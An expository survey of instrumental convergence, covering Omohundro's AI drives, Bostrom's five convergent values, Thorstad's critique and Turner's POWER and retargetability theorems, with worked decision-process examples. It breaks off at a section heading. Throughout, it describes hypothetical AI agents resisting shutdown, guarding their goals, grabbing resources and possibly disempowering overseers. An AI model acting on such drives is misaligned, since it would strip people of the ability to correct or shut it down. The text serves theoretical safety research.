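# The causes of instrumental convergence and whether incentives can keep it from causing disaster

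## What instrumental convergence is and what explaining it would take

Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with different final goals to find the same subgoals useful. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental subgoal only because it helps with a final goal, as a person might save money to travel. This tendency gives AI safety researchers a reason to worry about capable machines whose goals sound harmless. It might also let people predict something about a machine's behavior without knowing its goal.

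Three artificial agents might have unrelated goals. One tries to make as many paperclips as possible, another tries to turn the pixels of a webcam picture blue, and a third tries to make people look happy. None of these goals includes surviving or gaining computing resources. Yet each agent would have a reason to resist shutdown, because it can't work towards its goal while it is off. Each would also have a reason to gain computing resources, because they would help it plan better, and better planning helps with all three goals.

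None of the three needs a separate urge to survive. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates this with air travel. Everyone on an aeroplane has a ticket, but nobody needs a drive to buy tickets. Passengers need only want to go somewhere and know that a ticket will get them there.

### The first statements of the idea

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The argument is easiest to follow in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a short talk he gave on the paper in 2008. He began with a chess-playing robot and asked what it would do once it became powerful enough. He assumed only that the robot picks the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, so the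 argument applies whether it runs on neural nets or a theorem prover.

Such a robot can change its own software. Each change affects every later game, so the robot has a strong reason to improve its play and an equally strong reason to avoid corrupting its goal. It also has a reason to make its preferences consistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel. An agent without such flaws behaves as if it maximised a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. The robot can't play chess while it is switched off, so it will try to stay on. It will also try to get more space, time, matter and free energy, because these help with almost any goal. Omohundro allowed for unusual cases in which an agent would alter its own goals, for example by adding a taste for retaliation to deter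 attackers.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave instrumental convergence its present name. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go together with more or less any final goal. If that is right, nobody can infer a machine's goals from its intelligence or count on a very intelligent machine to arrive at decent ones. Instrumental convergence restores some predictability. Bostrom's thesis is that we can identify several instrumental values that, if attained, would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them.

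With that hedge, the thesis does not cover every goal, or every situation for the goals it does cover. A few lines earlier, Bostrom wrote more loosely that "almost any" intelligent agent was likely to pursue such subgoals, and much later argument depends on which wording is meant. He also disliked the word "drive", which suggests a psychological urge. People file tax returns to stay out of trouble, without having a drive to do so.

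He named five convergent values and gave exceptions to each.

| Convergent value | Why it helps with many final goals | Some of Bostrom's exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists later can act for its goal later | Software that can copy itself need not protect any one copy |
| Goal-content integrity (keeping the same final goal) | A future self with the same goal will go on working for it | A new goal may win a partner's trust, or take less storage |
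| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning leads to better decisions | Good outside advice may do as well, and learning has costs |
| Technological perfection | Better methods turn the same inputs into more of what the agent values | Development may cost more than it returns |
| Resource acquisition | Matter and energy serve construction, computing and defence | Without mature technology it may not pay, and rivals may have got there first |

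Parts of the list are disputed. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, for instance, contests goal preservation, arguing that an agent does not fail in pursuing a goal by dropping it. Bostrom thought the reasons for acquiring resources applied surprisingly widely. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep acquiring equipment to check repeatedly that there really are 32. But he said the agent would keep checking only while this did not require giving up anything it valued more. He also granted that rivals of similar power complicate the picture in ways that nobody yet fully understood.

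### Useful, pursued, catastrophic

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, cut the argument about shutdown down to its core: if your goal is to play good chess, and you play none while off, you should try to stay on. His nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with it, he reported, while very smart people went on disputing it vociferously. The sentence is hard to fault as far as it goes. Much of the dispute is about how far it goes, and here three claims need separating:

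1. A subgoal such as staying on or gaining resources would be useful for most final goals.
2. Intelligent agents will in fact pursue it.
3. They will pursue it to a degree that ends in catastrophe for humanity.

This division comes from David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which calls the three claims Goal Realization, Goal Pursuit and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Thorstad points out that Bostrom's thesis contains the first two, with the second inferred from the first. Many later authors state only Goal Realization, the claim about usefulness, and assume or argue that pursuit follows.

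An agent may not pursue something useful, for two reasons. The first is that a better option may be available. A $20,000 plane ticket would get a traveller to San Francisco, but so would a $400 one. Arbital therefore calls a class of strategies convergent only if, for the great majority of goals (90 per cent, as an arbitrary threshold), the best strategy that the agent can find belongs to that class. "Acquire resources" is broad enough to qualify quite easily, but "acquire resources by mining them with pickaxes" is too narrow, because some other method will probably work better. The same standard applies to strategies that people would find reassuring. Trading honestly with people would yield more paperclips than doing nothing, but another strategy might yield even more.

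The other gap arises when an agent cares about several things. Thorstad gives the example of money, which would help with many of his goals. He still would not rob a bank tomorrow, even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Something true of most possible goals can be false of one agent's actual goals. If a certain oak tree is precious to you, it makes no difference how many other goals would be served by cutting it down for timber.

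Whether power-seeking is catastrophic depends on how far it goes. Most people want a salary, far fewer would rob a bank for money, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. So an argument that AI systems will seek some power doesn't establish that they will seek enough to disempower everyone else. Thorstad holds that establishing this requires showing that the agents would care so little about the consequences that they would accept humanity's complete disempowerment in pursuit of their goals.

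Thorstad's bank example works because he has scruples to weigh against the money, so it does not settle the matter in the other direction. An agent that cared only about paperclips would have no scruples. Such an agent is possible under the orthogonality thesis, though the thesis gives no estimate of how likely anyone is to build one. Good behaviour would also be weak evidence that an agent has scruples. Bostrom describes a machine that calculates the digits of pi and cooperates with people as long as cooperation yields the most digits. It would stop cooperating as soon as destroying humanity would yield more. So the disagreement is largely about what real systems will care about besides their main task, and what situations they will face.

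### A small model of choice

The theorems on convergence mostly concern a simplified kind of world called a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of states, the actions available to the agent in each state, and the probability that each action will lead to each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and the chosen action, not on earlier states or actions. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, the state is what the screen shows, and the actions are joystick moves.

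Suppose a robot is standing at its own off switch. It can turn itself off permanently, or it can walk into a hallway, from which it can enter a workshop or a library and stay there permanently. A reward function gives each state a number, which the robot receives for every step it spends there: 0.6 for being off, 0 for the hallway, 1 for the workshop and 0.2 for the library. The reward function represents the robot's final goal, so a different goal would give the same states different numbers.

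A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. "Walk into the hallway, then enter the workshop" is one. A policy is optimal if no other earns more expected reward, and which policy that is depends on how much the future counts. The discount rate, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which each further step into the future reduces the weight of reward. (Economists often use the term the other way round, so that a high rate means impatience. Here a rate near 1 means farsightedness.) The two main options then compare as follows:

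- Turning off earns 0.6 + 0.6γ + 0.6γ² + …, which sums to 0.6/(1 − γ).
- Going to the workshop earns 0 + γ + γ² + …, which sums to γ/(1 − γ).

The workshop is the better choice whenever γ is above 0.6. At γ = 0.5 the robot does better to turn itself off, by 1.2 to 1. At γ = 0.9 it does better to stay on, by 9 to 6. The goal and the building are the same in both cases, which differ only in how much the robot values later rewards.

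Unlike real agents, the robot sees the whole state of its finite world and always finds the optimal policy. Reward also plays a different role when developers train an AI system: it is a signal that adjusts the system's internal parameters, and the finished system may end up pursuing something else. A theorem about optimal policies therefore shows what would best serve a given goal, and predicting what a trained system will do requires a further argument.

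### What would count as an explanation

The research discussed here aims for a "gears-level" account of convergence, which explains it by the parts of a system and how they act on one another. One could also establish convergence by working out the best strategy for each of many goals and noting that most of these strategies involve staying on. But that would only show a correlation between having a goal and avoiding shutdown, without explaining why it holds or where it would stop holding.

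The term comes from *Gears in understanding*, a post by Valentine on the online forum LessWrong, who used it for how tightly a model's variables constrain each other. The standard illustration, in LessWrong's *Gears level*, is a box of gears. Someone who sees a row of interlocked gears turning alternately clockwise and anticlockwise can work out which way a hidden one turns, and would find it very hard to imagine that gear turning the other way while the rest carried on as before. Valentine offered tests of this kind, such as whether one could rederive a forgotten variable from the others, but cautioned that they help to recognise the property and do not define it.

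The robot at its switch has gears in this sense. Suppose the robot is very farsighted and nobody knows its reward function, so that being off, the workshop and the library are equally likely to carry the highest reward. Staying on is then optimal two times in three, because two of the three places where the robot can end up require it to stay on. Now suppose that being off is no longer final, because engineers collect the robot and let it choose among four new rooms, each as likely as the workshop or the library to be the best. Four of the six possible endings now require switching off, so switching off is optimal two times in three. The range of possible goals is as neutral as before, but the change in layout has reversed the convergence. Someone who knew only that most agents stay on would have predicted the wrong result.

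Alex Turner, whose work appears throughout this subject, began asking what causes instrumental convergence after designing a proposed remedy. His method penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve a set of randomly chosen goals. He hoped this would also preserve its ability to do what people really wanted. The method worked well in small test worlds, but he said on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, that in 2019 he had no formal answer to why it should. His intuition was that the abilities to achieve different goals go together, because an agent that dies can't achieve any of them. He wrote his next paper to find out what "about the structure of the world" makes this so.

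The program that grew out of this work has three questions. The first is what causes convergence. *The Causes of Power-seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a series of essays by Turner, breaks this question down into where convergence comes from, when it occurs, how strong it is and what the mathematics looks like. Part of his answer is a formal measure called POWER, roughly how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals.

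The second question is when convergence ends in disaster. In *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, Turner proposes that unaligned goals tend to have catastrophic optimal policies because of incentives to seek power. A goal is aligned if fully pursuing it gives the results that its designers or humanity want.

The third question is whether incentives can prevent disaster without an aligned goal. In *Reframing Impact*, an earlier series published under his forum name, Turner (TurnTrout, 2019) asked how people might "avert catastrophic incentives" in agents that maximise utility. Omohundro's definition allows for such a remedy, since his drives are present unless someone counteracts them. A remedy of this kind would be useful if aligned goals are hard to specify, and Turner told AXRP that he thought only a very small set of objectives would avoid a catastrophic outcome when an AI maximised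 them. One unproven hypothesis is that no incentive will reliably prevent disaster unless the agent's final goal is already aligned.

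## Theorems about agents that choose optimally

In *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, Turner (2019) built a mathematical theory from counting arguments like the one about the robot at its off switch. Over the next two years, he and several co-authors reworked it into *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, whose theorems need fewer assumptions.

The agents in this theory act in an MDP with finitely many states and always follow the best policy for their reward function. Nothing in the set-up makes them want resources or survival. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares had assumed in an earlier formal model that agents' goals depend on resources. Turner wanted to know whether the layout of an environment could produce convergence without that assumption.

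### A measure of power

In everyday speech, power often means the ability to achieve goals in general. Money is a kind of power because it helps with many goals, though banknotes would do little for somebody living alone near another star. Turner's measure, POWER, gives each state of an MDP a number for this ability. Pick a goal at random, work out how well the best policy for that goal would do from the state, and average over all the goals one might have picked:

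POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

- s is the state, and γ is the discount rate.
- R is a reward function picked at random from some distribution, and R(s) is the reward it gives to state s.
- V*(s, γ) is the largest discounted total of reward that any policy can earn under R when it starts from s.
- E stands for the average over the random choice of R.

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change the reward for being there. The remaining rewards start at the next step with weight γ, so dividing by γ makes the weights 1, γ, γ² and so on. These add up to 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying by 1 − γ turns the total into a weighted average of the rewards. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, POWER does too. Without the factor of 1 − γ, POWER would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

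One action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. Power-seeking is therefore a matter of degree, and it can change from one step to the next. A clown who steals millions from gangsters and then burns the money has taken one action that seeks POWER and another that gives it up. POWER also depends on the time scale. If one roommate chooses today's ice cream shop and the other chooses where they live next year, the first has more POWER in the short term but less in the long term.

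A separate quantity, optimality probability, measures convergence itself. It is the probability that an action is optimal in a given state when R is drawn from a given distribution. If staying on has a higher optimality probability than switching off, staying on is the best choice for more goals, weighted by how likely each goal is. The two measures usually go together but can differ, just as a runner with a better average finishing position usually, but not always, has more wins.

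### The candy example

Turner's simplest illustration has the same layout as the robot at its switch. An agent can take some candy or wait. If it waits, it can then choose between a chocolate bar and a hug from a friend. Candy, chocolate and hug are all final, so the agent goes on receiving the reward for whichever it chose. Each state, including waiting, has its own reward, an independent random number between 0 and 1 with every value equally likely.

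The highest of n such numbers is n/(n + 1) on average. This gives the POWER of each position for a very farsighted agent:

- At the start, three endings are available, so POWER is 3/4.
- At "wait", two endings remain, so POWER is 2/3.
- At "candy", the agent has no choices left, so POWER is 1/2, the average of a single random number.

For a short-sighted agent, with γ near 0, only the next step counts. The agent can move from the start state to either of two states, candy or wait, so POWER at the start is 2/3.

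The probability that waiting is optimal also depends on γ. Candy earns its reward c at every step. Waiting earns a weighted average, (1 − γ)w + γm, where w is the reward for waiting and m is the better of chocolate and hug. Since c is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the probability that it falls below a given number in that range equals that number. The probability that waiting is optimal is therefore the expected value of this weighted average, which is (1 − γ)/2 + 2γ/3, or 1/2 + γ/6.

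| Discount rate | POWER at the start | Probability that waiting is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Near 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

As the agent becomes more farsighted, both numbers rise for the same reason: the choice that waiting keeps open counts for more.

POWER also discounts options that take longer to reach. Suppose one state offers an immediate choice between two final rooms, and another offers a choice among three after one step in a corridor. The first has a POWER of 2/3. The second has (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4, which is larger only if γ is above 2/3. A simple count of reachable states would ignore this delay and treat a room that the agent can only pass through as equal to one where it can stay. Turner rejected such counts for that reason. He also considered empowerment, a measure from information theory of how much an agent's actions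 affect what it observes a set number of steps later. Someone has to choose that number of steps, and in some layouts the result keeps switching as the number alternates between odd and even.

### Shutdown as one ending among eleven

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* contains a small grid world in which an agent should reach one square and avoid another. A sceptic can object that whether a sensible agent avoids the bad square depends entirely on which goal one picks, because some reward function makes that square the best place to be.

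Turner answered with a counting argument. His version of the grid has eleven states, and the agent can stay in any of them indefinitely. A sufficiently farsighted agent will go to the state with the highest reward and stay there. If the eleven rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to be the best. Such an agent will therefore settle in the bad square for 1 reward function in 11 and avoid it for the other 10.

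If the bad square represents shutdown, the same fraction applies when the agent will be shut down unless it takes preventive action. Turner notes that it doesn't matter how complicated the prevention is. A sufficiently farsighted agent loses little by taking a long detour to a permanent reward. With more final states in the model, the share of goals that favour shutdown falls further.

How farsighted the agent must be depends on its reward function. Suppose shutdown gives a reward of 0.99 per step, and the best alternative gives 1 per step but takes one unrewarded step to reach. The agent will choose the alternative only if its discount factor γ is above 0.99. For any γ below 1, some reward functions would make the agent choose differently if γ were higher, though these become rarer as γ approaches 1.

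The result also depends on modelling shutdown as a single state. Turner argued that nobody needs to write down an MDP of the real world to apply the theorem, since no reasonable model with a single shutdown state would have most agents accept shutdown. But an MDP state describes the whole modelled world, and the real world keeps changing after a machine is shut down. An agent that cares about what happens afterwards would distinguish many states in which it is off, and a fair count would have to include them all. The count reversed in this way when the engineers collected the robot and offered it four new rooms.

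### Shuffling the rewards

The calculations so far assume that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. Some such assumption was necessary, because a tailored distribution can make any action optimal. For example, if only candy ever carried a reward, taking candy would be best for every goal. But real goals don't assign rewards at random. Turner suspected, but had not proved, that the conclusion would also hold for more realistic goals, such as cleaning a room, making a vaccine or making coffee, none of which a deactivated agent can do.

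The 2021 version replaced the assumption with an argument about permutations. Shuffling any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way produces a collection of reward functions, called its orbit. The argument concerns how many members of each orbit favour one action over another.

For a very farsighted agent in the candy example, only the three endings matter. Suppose their rewards are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 in some order. There are six ways to assign them:

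| Candy | Chocolate | Hug | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Take candy |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Take candy |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | Wait |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | Wait |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Wait |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Wait |

Waiting is best in four variants and candy in two. A general proof doesn't need to list the cases. In any variant where candy is the best ending, swapping the rewards of candy and chocolate makes chocolate the best ending, so the agent should wait. Repeating the swap undoes it, so different starting variants lead to different results. Each variant that favours candy therefore has its own partner that favours waiting, and the variants that favour candy can't outnumber those that favour waiting. Ties don't affect this, because the comparison counts only variants that strictly favour one side.

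The argument works for any numbers in place of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, so it needs no assumption about how likely different rewards are. Turner and his co-authors apply the same shuffling to whole distributions over reward functions. Someone might believe, perhaps correctly, that an agent probably likes candy, but most rearrangements of that belief, with the states' roles exchanged, would favour waiting.

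"Most" in these theorems therefore means most rearrangements of the rewards, each counted equally, whether or not anyone would ever build an agent with that goal. Developers don't choose goals by shuffling rewards, and they might aim for exactly the minority that accepts shutdown. To apply the theorems to a real system, one has to argue that its goal isn't atypical of its orbit in the relevant respect. The 2021 theorems also guarantee only that at least as many rearrangements favor the side with more options as favor the other side. Turner and his co-authors conjectured that a choice with 500 times as many options would be favored by a correspondingly large margin.

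### The two main results

One theorem concerns where farsighted agents can end up. An ending can be a state where the agent stays permanently or a cycle it repeats forever. Suppose one set of endings contains a copy of another, meaning that some relabelling of the states turns every ending in the smaller set into an ending in the larger. Suppose also that neither set shares states with any other ending worth choosing. Then, for most reward functions in the voting sense, finishing in the larger set is at least as good as finishing in the smaller. A related result shows that a state has at least as much POWER as another if it can reach a copy of the other's endings.

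The claim about optimal choices holds for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, the limiting case γ = 1. POWER changes smoothly with γ, so a strict difference in POWER at the limit persists when γ is close enough to 1. The same is true of optimality probability when rewards are drawn independently from a continuous distribution, as in the candy example.

Noughts and crosses shows how the count works. Suppose the agent gets a random reward for each final board instead of a reward for winning. In a position where five moves end the game and a sixth leaves five other final boards within reach, a farsighted agent has ten possible endings. The sixth move is optimal for half of all goals, and each of the others is optimal for a tenth. Pac-Man is similar, because touching a ghost leads to a single "game over" screen, while avoiding ghosts keeps many other endings available.

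This counting works only if the endings are of the same kind. A cycle through three states earns the average of their rewards, which tends to be less extreme than a single reward, so the cycle can't be counted as equivalent to staying in one state. Turner conjectured that longer cycles are less likely to be optimal when rewards are uniformly distributed.

The other main theorem applies at every discount rate, but its conditions are stricter. Suppose an agent can enter a west corridor that leads to one room, or an east corridor that leads to two. The east side contains a complete copy of the west side, a corridor followed by a room. For any reward function that favours going west, we can swap the rewards of the two corridors, and swap the western room's reward with that of one eastern room. The route to that eastern room now earns what the western route earned before at each step, and the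 western route earns what that eastern route did. East is therefore the better choice at any discount rate, and the extra eastern room can only add to its advantage.

In general, the theorem requires that one action makes available a copy of every course of events that the other allows. For the claim about optimal choices, the two actions must also be the only ways into the regions they lead to. If both conditions hold, the action with more options is at least as good for most reward functions. The corresponding claim about POWER replaces the second condition with a weaker one, that the agent cannot return from the smaller region to the original choice.

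The candy example fails the copying test because candy gives its final reward from the first step, while chocolate comes only after a step of waiting. Relabelling the states can't remove that delay, so only the theorem about endings applies to this example.

### Cases where the less powerful choice wins

Turner first claimed, without qualification, that optimal policies tend to seek power. Vanessa Kosoy and Rohin Shah pointed out that he had misread one of his theorems, and he corrected the claim. Seeking POWER is not always the more probable choice, and counterexamples show why the theorems need their conditions.

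In one example, an agent at a crossroads can go up to a glade and stay there, or go right to an oasis and on to a rock, where it can choose between the mountains and a house. It can't turn back. Going right preserves a choice, so it gives the agent more POWER than going up. The rewards are independent, and the probability that a reward is below x is x², so high rewards are more common than low ones. The discount rate is 0.12.

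Turner gave the probability that going up is optimal as about 91 per cent, but his own formula for the case gives 50.9 per cent. The higher figure can't be right, because at this discount rate the agent is mostly comparing the glade with the oasis, and their rewards come from the same distribution. The oasis accounts for 88 per cent of the value of going right, the rock for 10.6 per cent, and the better of the two endings for only 1.4 per cent. The less powerful choice is still more likely to be optimal, which is all that Turner's paper claims for the example and all that a counterexample needs. But the margin is tiny. The probability that going up is optimal peaks at about 51.1 per cent, with γ near 0.21, and the margin disappears when γ reaches about 0.43. For a very farsighted agent, the probability falls to one third.

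The effect comes from averaging. The reward for the glade is a single draw, while the value of going right mixes several draws, which makes extreme values rarer. When high rewards are common, a single draw exceeds the average more often than not. Here the average reward is 2/3, and a single draw exceeds it with probability 5/9. The choice at the end of the right-hand route favors going right, but a short-sighted agent gives it too little weight to make up for this. With uniformly distributed rewards, a single draw is as likely to be above the average as below it, so the glade loses its advantage and going right is optimal with probability 1/2 + γ²/6.

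So a layout can produce convergence under one distribution of rewards and not under another. Turner proved that no rule based on the layout alone can identify every case in which seeking POWER is more likely to be optimal. The theorems give sufficient conditions, and when those conditions don't hold, seeking POWER may or may not be more likely to be optimal.

In another counterexample, the agent is farsighted and its rewards are uniformly distributed. From its starting point it can go to a lodge or to a station. At the lodge it can stay forever or go on to the station, which leads to two final destinations. The lodge therefore offers three endings and has a POWER of 3/4, while the station offers two and has a POWER of 2/3. Yet going to the lodge is optimal only one time in three, because an agent that wants one of the two final destinations can go straight to the station. The theorems don't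 cover this case because their conditions exclude overlapping regions, and both first moves give access to the station.

### Why optimal agents spend power

The theorem shows that most goals favour the first move that gives up less POWER, but optimal agents don't hoard it. In the candy example, a farsighted agent's POWER starts at 3/4, falls to 2/3 if it waits, and ends at 1/2, with no options left, whichever ending it picks.

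If the agent could also stay at the start forever, doing so would keep its POWER as high as possible, since every ending would remain within reach. But staying would be the best policy for only one goal in four, those that rate the start above candy, chocolate and hug. Turner compares agents that leave to consumers, who earn money to spend it.

POWER, the formal measure, differs from power in the ordinary sense. In the farsighted limit, a state's POWER already accounts for everything the agent could later bring about from that state. A poor agent with a sure route to riches therefore has the POWER of the riches from the beginning. If it can also stay where it is, no action can raise its POWER in expectation. In the theorems, "seeking POWER" means choosing the available option with more POWER, which may still leave the agent with less than it had before.

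Although the results suggest that most goals favour keeping options open, they don't imply that optimal agents will avoid irreversible changes. An agent keeps options open only until it knows which one it wants, and an optimal agent in these models knows from the start. It also keeps open the options that matter to its own goal, which may not be the ones people would like to preserve.

### Limits of the theorems

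Later versions removed two of the restrictions of 2019 and kept the others:

| Assumption | 2019 version | 2021 version |
|---|---|---|
| Each action has one certain result | Required | No longer required |
| Rewards are independent draws from one distribution | Required | Replaced by the count over permutations |
| The environment has finitely many states | Required | Required |
| The agent observes the complete state | Required | Required |
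| The agent follows an optimal policy | Required | Required |

Assuming optimal policies distorts the measure of power as well as the predictions. Some policy has you buy the winning lottery ticket, so you count as able to win the lottery under POWER, though nobody would ordinarily say you are. In a more careful example from Turner, an agent has an astronomical number of actions. If it goes left, it can easily find two outcomes. If it goes right, it can easily find one, and two more are each reached by only one of the available actions. POWER is higher on the right, but an agent that learns by trial and error would almost certainly never discover the extra outcomes, so in practice it can do more on the left. Turner therefore sketched a version of POWER that averages over the policies an agent would actually come up with.

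The theorems also concern a single agent, so they leave open whether its power-seeking hurts anyone else. Turner wrote that an agent might have to disempower its supervisors to gain maximal power over a real environment, and that he expected such agents to accumulate resources at others' expense, but he left the proof to future work. In Thorstad's division, the theorems bear on which subgoals would be useful for most goals, and the claim that catastrophe follows is a further step. Running an agent in the real world also isn't enough to make the theorems apply there. An optimal Pac-Man player, for example, seeks POWER only inside the maze.

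Turner also said that the results don't show how hard it would be to discourage power-seeking by rewarding good behaviour. Such rewards would change which reward functions are likely, and the theorems don't establish how much developers could change those likelihoods. He suspected that discouraging power-seeking this way would be difficult to do reliably.

Turner also stated explicitly that the theorems don't prove that superintelligent systems will seek power, because the policies that systems learn in realistic tasks are rarely optimal. In 2023 he went further and called the work correct in its narrow claims but practically irrelevant to alignment, since it treats reward as the goal of a trained system. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) had already dropped the requirement of optimality and turned to retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable if changing its parameters can redirect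 it to many different outcomes.

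## Theorems about imperfect and trained agents

Developers of large AI systems train a network over many rounds and stop when it performs well enough. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* analyzes optimal policies and leaves learned policies, the kind this training produces, to future work.

Turner and Tadepalli found in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that the argument about swapping rewards holds even if the agent doesn't choose well, as long as someone can redirect its choice.

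### Redirecting a decision procedure

Suppose a ghost can kill Pac-Man at once, or he can stay alive and finish with a cherry or an apple. Some procedure picks the ending based on a setting that we can change. The setting might be a utility function, the reward used in training, or just a number. For example, the procedure might send Pac-Man to the ghost if the number is 1 and to a fruit if it is 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6. This procedure has no goal and optimises nothing, yet five of its six settings keep Pac-Man alive.

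A procedure that sends him to the ghost whatever the setting is not retargetable, and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

The formal definition compares a smaller set of outcomes, A (here the ghost), with a larger set, B (the two fruits). A procedure is retargetable from A to B by n permutations if, for every setting that makes A more likely than B, we can rearrange the setting in n ways that meet three conditions:

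- Each rearranged setting makes B more likely than A.
- Each rearranged setting is one that the procedure allows.
- Two different permutations never produce the same setting, even from different starting points.

If these conditions hold, at least n times as many settings in each orbit favour B as favour A. This is because each setting that favours A yields n settings that favour B, and the last condition ensures that we never count one of them twice. The result also proves the 2021 conjecture that if one choice offers 500 copies of what another offers, at least 500 times as many reward functions in each orbit favour it over the other.

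### Why settling for "good enough" doesn't help

A satisficer is an agent that picks at random among all the options that reach some threshold. Such an agent might seem safer than a maximiser, because it doesn't pursue the best outcome at any cost. Turner and Tadepalli tested this on the Pac-Man example, with utilities of 10, 5 and 0 and a threshold of 3:

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Chance of the ghost | Chance of a fruit |
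|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

For the satisficer, a fruit is more likely than the ghost in two of the six cases and equally likely in the other four. Under the theorem, at least twice as many cases must favour a fruit as favour the ghost, which holds here because no case favours the ghost. In a caption, Turner and Tadepalli put the share of cases that strictly favour a fruit at two-thirds. That is right for a maximiser, but their figures for the satisficer give one-third.

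Averaged over the six cases, the satisficer ends with a fruit two times in three, whatever the threshold. At a threshold of 7, only the ending worth 10 qualifies, so the agent behaves like a maximiser and takes a fruit in four of the six cases. At a threshold of 0, every ending qualifies, and the agent takes a fruit with probability 2/3 in each case.

The average stays the same because the rule depends only on utilities. For the rule, a ghost differs from a cherry only in the utility assigned to it, so across all the ways of assigning the utilities, each ending must be picked equally often. The same reasoning covers any rule that depends only on utilities and always picks something, even one that picks the worst option.

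Turner and Tadepalli proved a general version for choices that depend only on the expected utilities of the options. It covers agents that favour better options without always taking the best, and agents that draw a few options at random and keep the best of them. It also covers some quantilizers, which pick at random from the top fraction of options and which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 as a safer alternative to maximisers. The proof for quantilizers assumes a starting distribution in which every outcome is equally likely. Turner and Tadepalli conjectured that it extends to starting distributions in which each outcome in the larger set is at least as likely as any in the smaller. Neither the proof nor the conjecture covers a quantilizer whose starting distribution is concentrated on harmless outcomes.

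All these agents are imperfect only in how they choose an ending, and they always reach the one they choose. Someone who picks a random destination and drives there will mostly stay on the road, whereas someone who turns the steering wheel at random will soon crash. The satisficer result therefore applies to fully competent agents with modest aims, and most trained systems are not fully competent.

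For procedures that stop early, Turner and Tadepalli conjectured that, under mild conditions, a procedure that approaches a retargetable one as it runs longer will show the same tendency after some finite time. They did not see how to apply their theorem to partially observable environments with infinitely many states.

### Learning to play Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli then studied agents that learn. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. Rewards are rare, which made the game notoriously hard for learning algorithms. Here we retarget the training process and ask what the resulting policies will do.

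Turner and Tadepalli's simplest case covers only the player's first move, which can be up, down, left, right or jump. A learning algorithm tries these moves over 100 trials, mostly repeating the best one so far and sometimes exploring another, then keeps the one that earned the most. At an exploration rate of 20 per cent, the chance that it never tries the best move is at most 0.6 per cent. They proved that the algorithm learns one of the other four moves under at least four times as many reward assignments as it learns "down". This is a theorem about a trained policy, but the behaviour is not power-seeking, which arises when changing the reward changes where the agent ends up rather than which button it presses. If every move except "down" killed the player, the algorithm would still usually learn one of the fatal moves.

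Turner and Tadepalli therefore next considered whether the agent leaves the first room. Suppose the agent is a perfect planner whose reward depends only on the screen it sees at step 1,000. It can reach far more screens by leaving, because there are more rooms and more combinations of items. If the screens that require leaving outnumber the others by n to 1, at least n times as many reward functions in each orbit favour leaving as favour staying. Their proof of this takes the difference in the number of screens as given, and they argued for that difference informally.

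A designer is unlikely to set a separate reward for every screen, so the paper also considers rewards that depend only on how many of each item the player holds. Four numbers, one for each type of item, then fix the whole reward function. A player who stays in the first room can finish with a key or with nothing. One who leaves can finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. If the value of keys makes staying worthwhile, swapping it with the value of any of the other three items makes leaving worthwhile. For a perfect planner, the ratio of reward functions that favor leaving to those that favor staying is therefore at least three to one.

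They argued that how retargetable an actual learning algorithm is depends on how well it explores. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room, whatever the items are worth. Rewards in rooms it never visits can't affect what it learns, so nobody can retarget it to those rooms. They then imagined a better algorithm that can explore three more rooms. If it trains an agent to stay for the key, the key must be worth more than the sword, and swapping their values will make it train an agent that leaves. This assumes the agent goes for the more valuable item once it knows how to get both. Go-Explore, a more recent algorithm, probably explores well enough to be even more retargetable.

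In what they labelled as speculation, Turner and Tadepalli suggested that retargetability should rise with ability, because more impressive algorithms are often impressive for how many different outcomes people can direct them to. Sufficiently advanced training would then produce agents that seek power in the real world under most settings of the reward. If so, a weak agent's harmlessness is no assurance about a stronger agent trained in the same way, since the weak one may simply lack the ability to gain power. They also noted that an aligned agent might seek power for good reasons, and that the argument doesn't apply to a procedure that isn't retargetable.

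### Goals that fit the training

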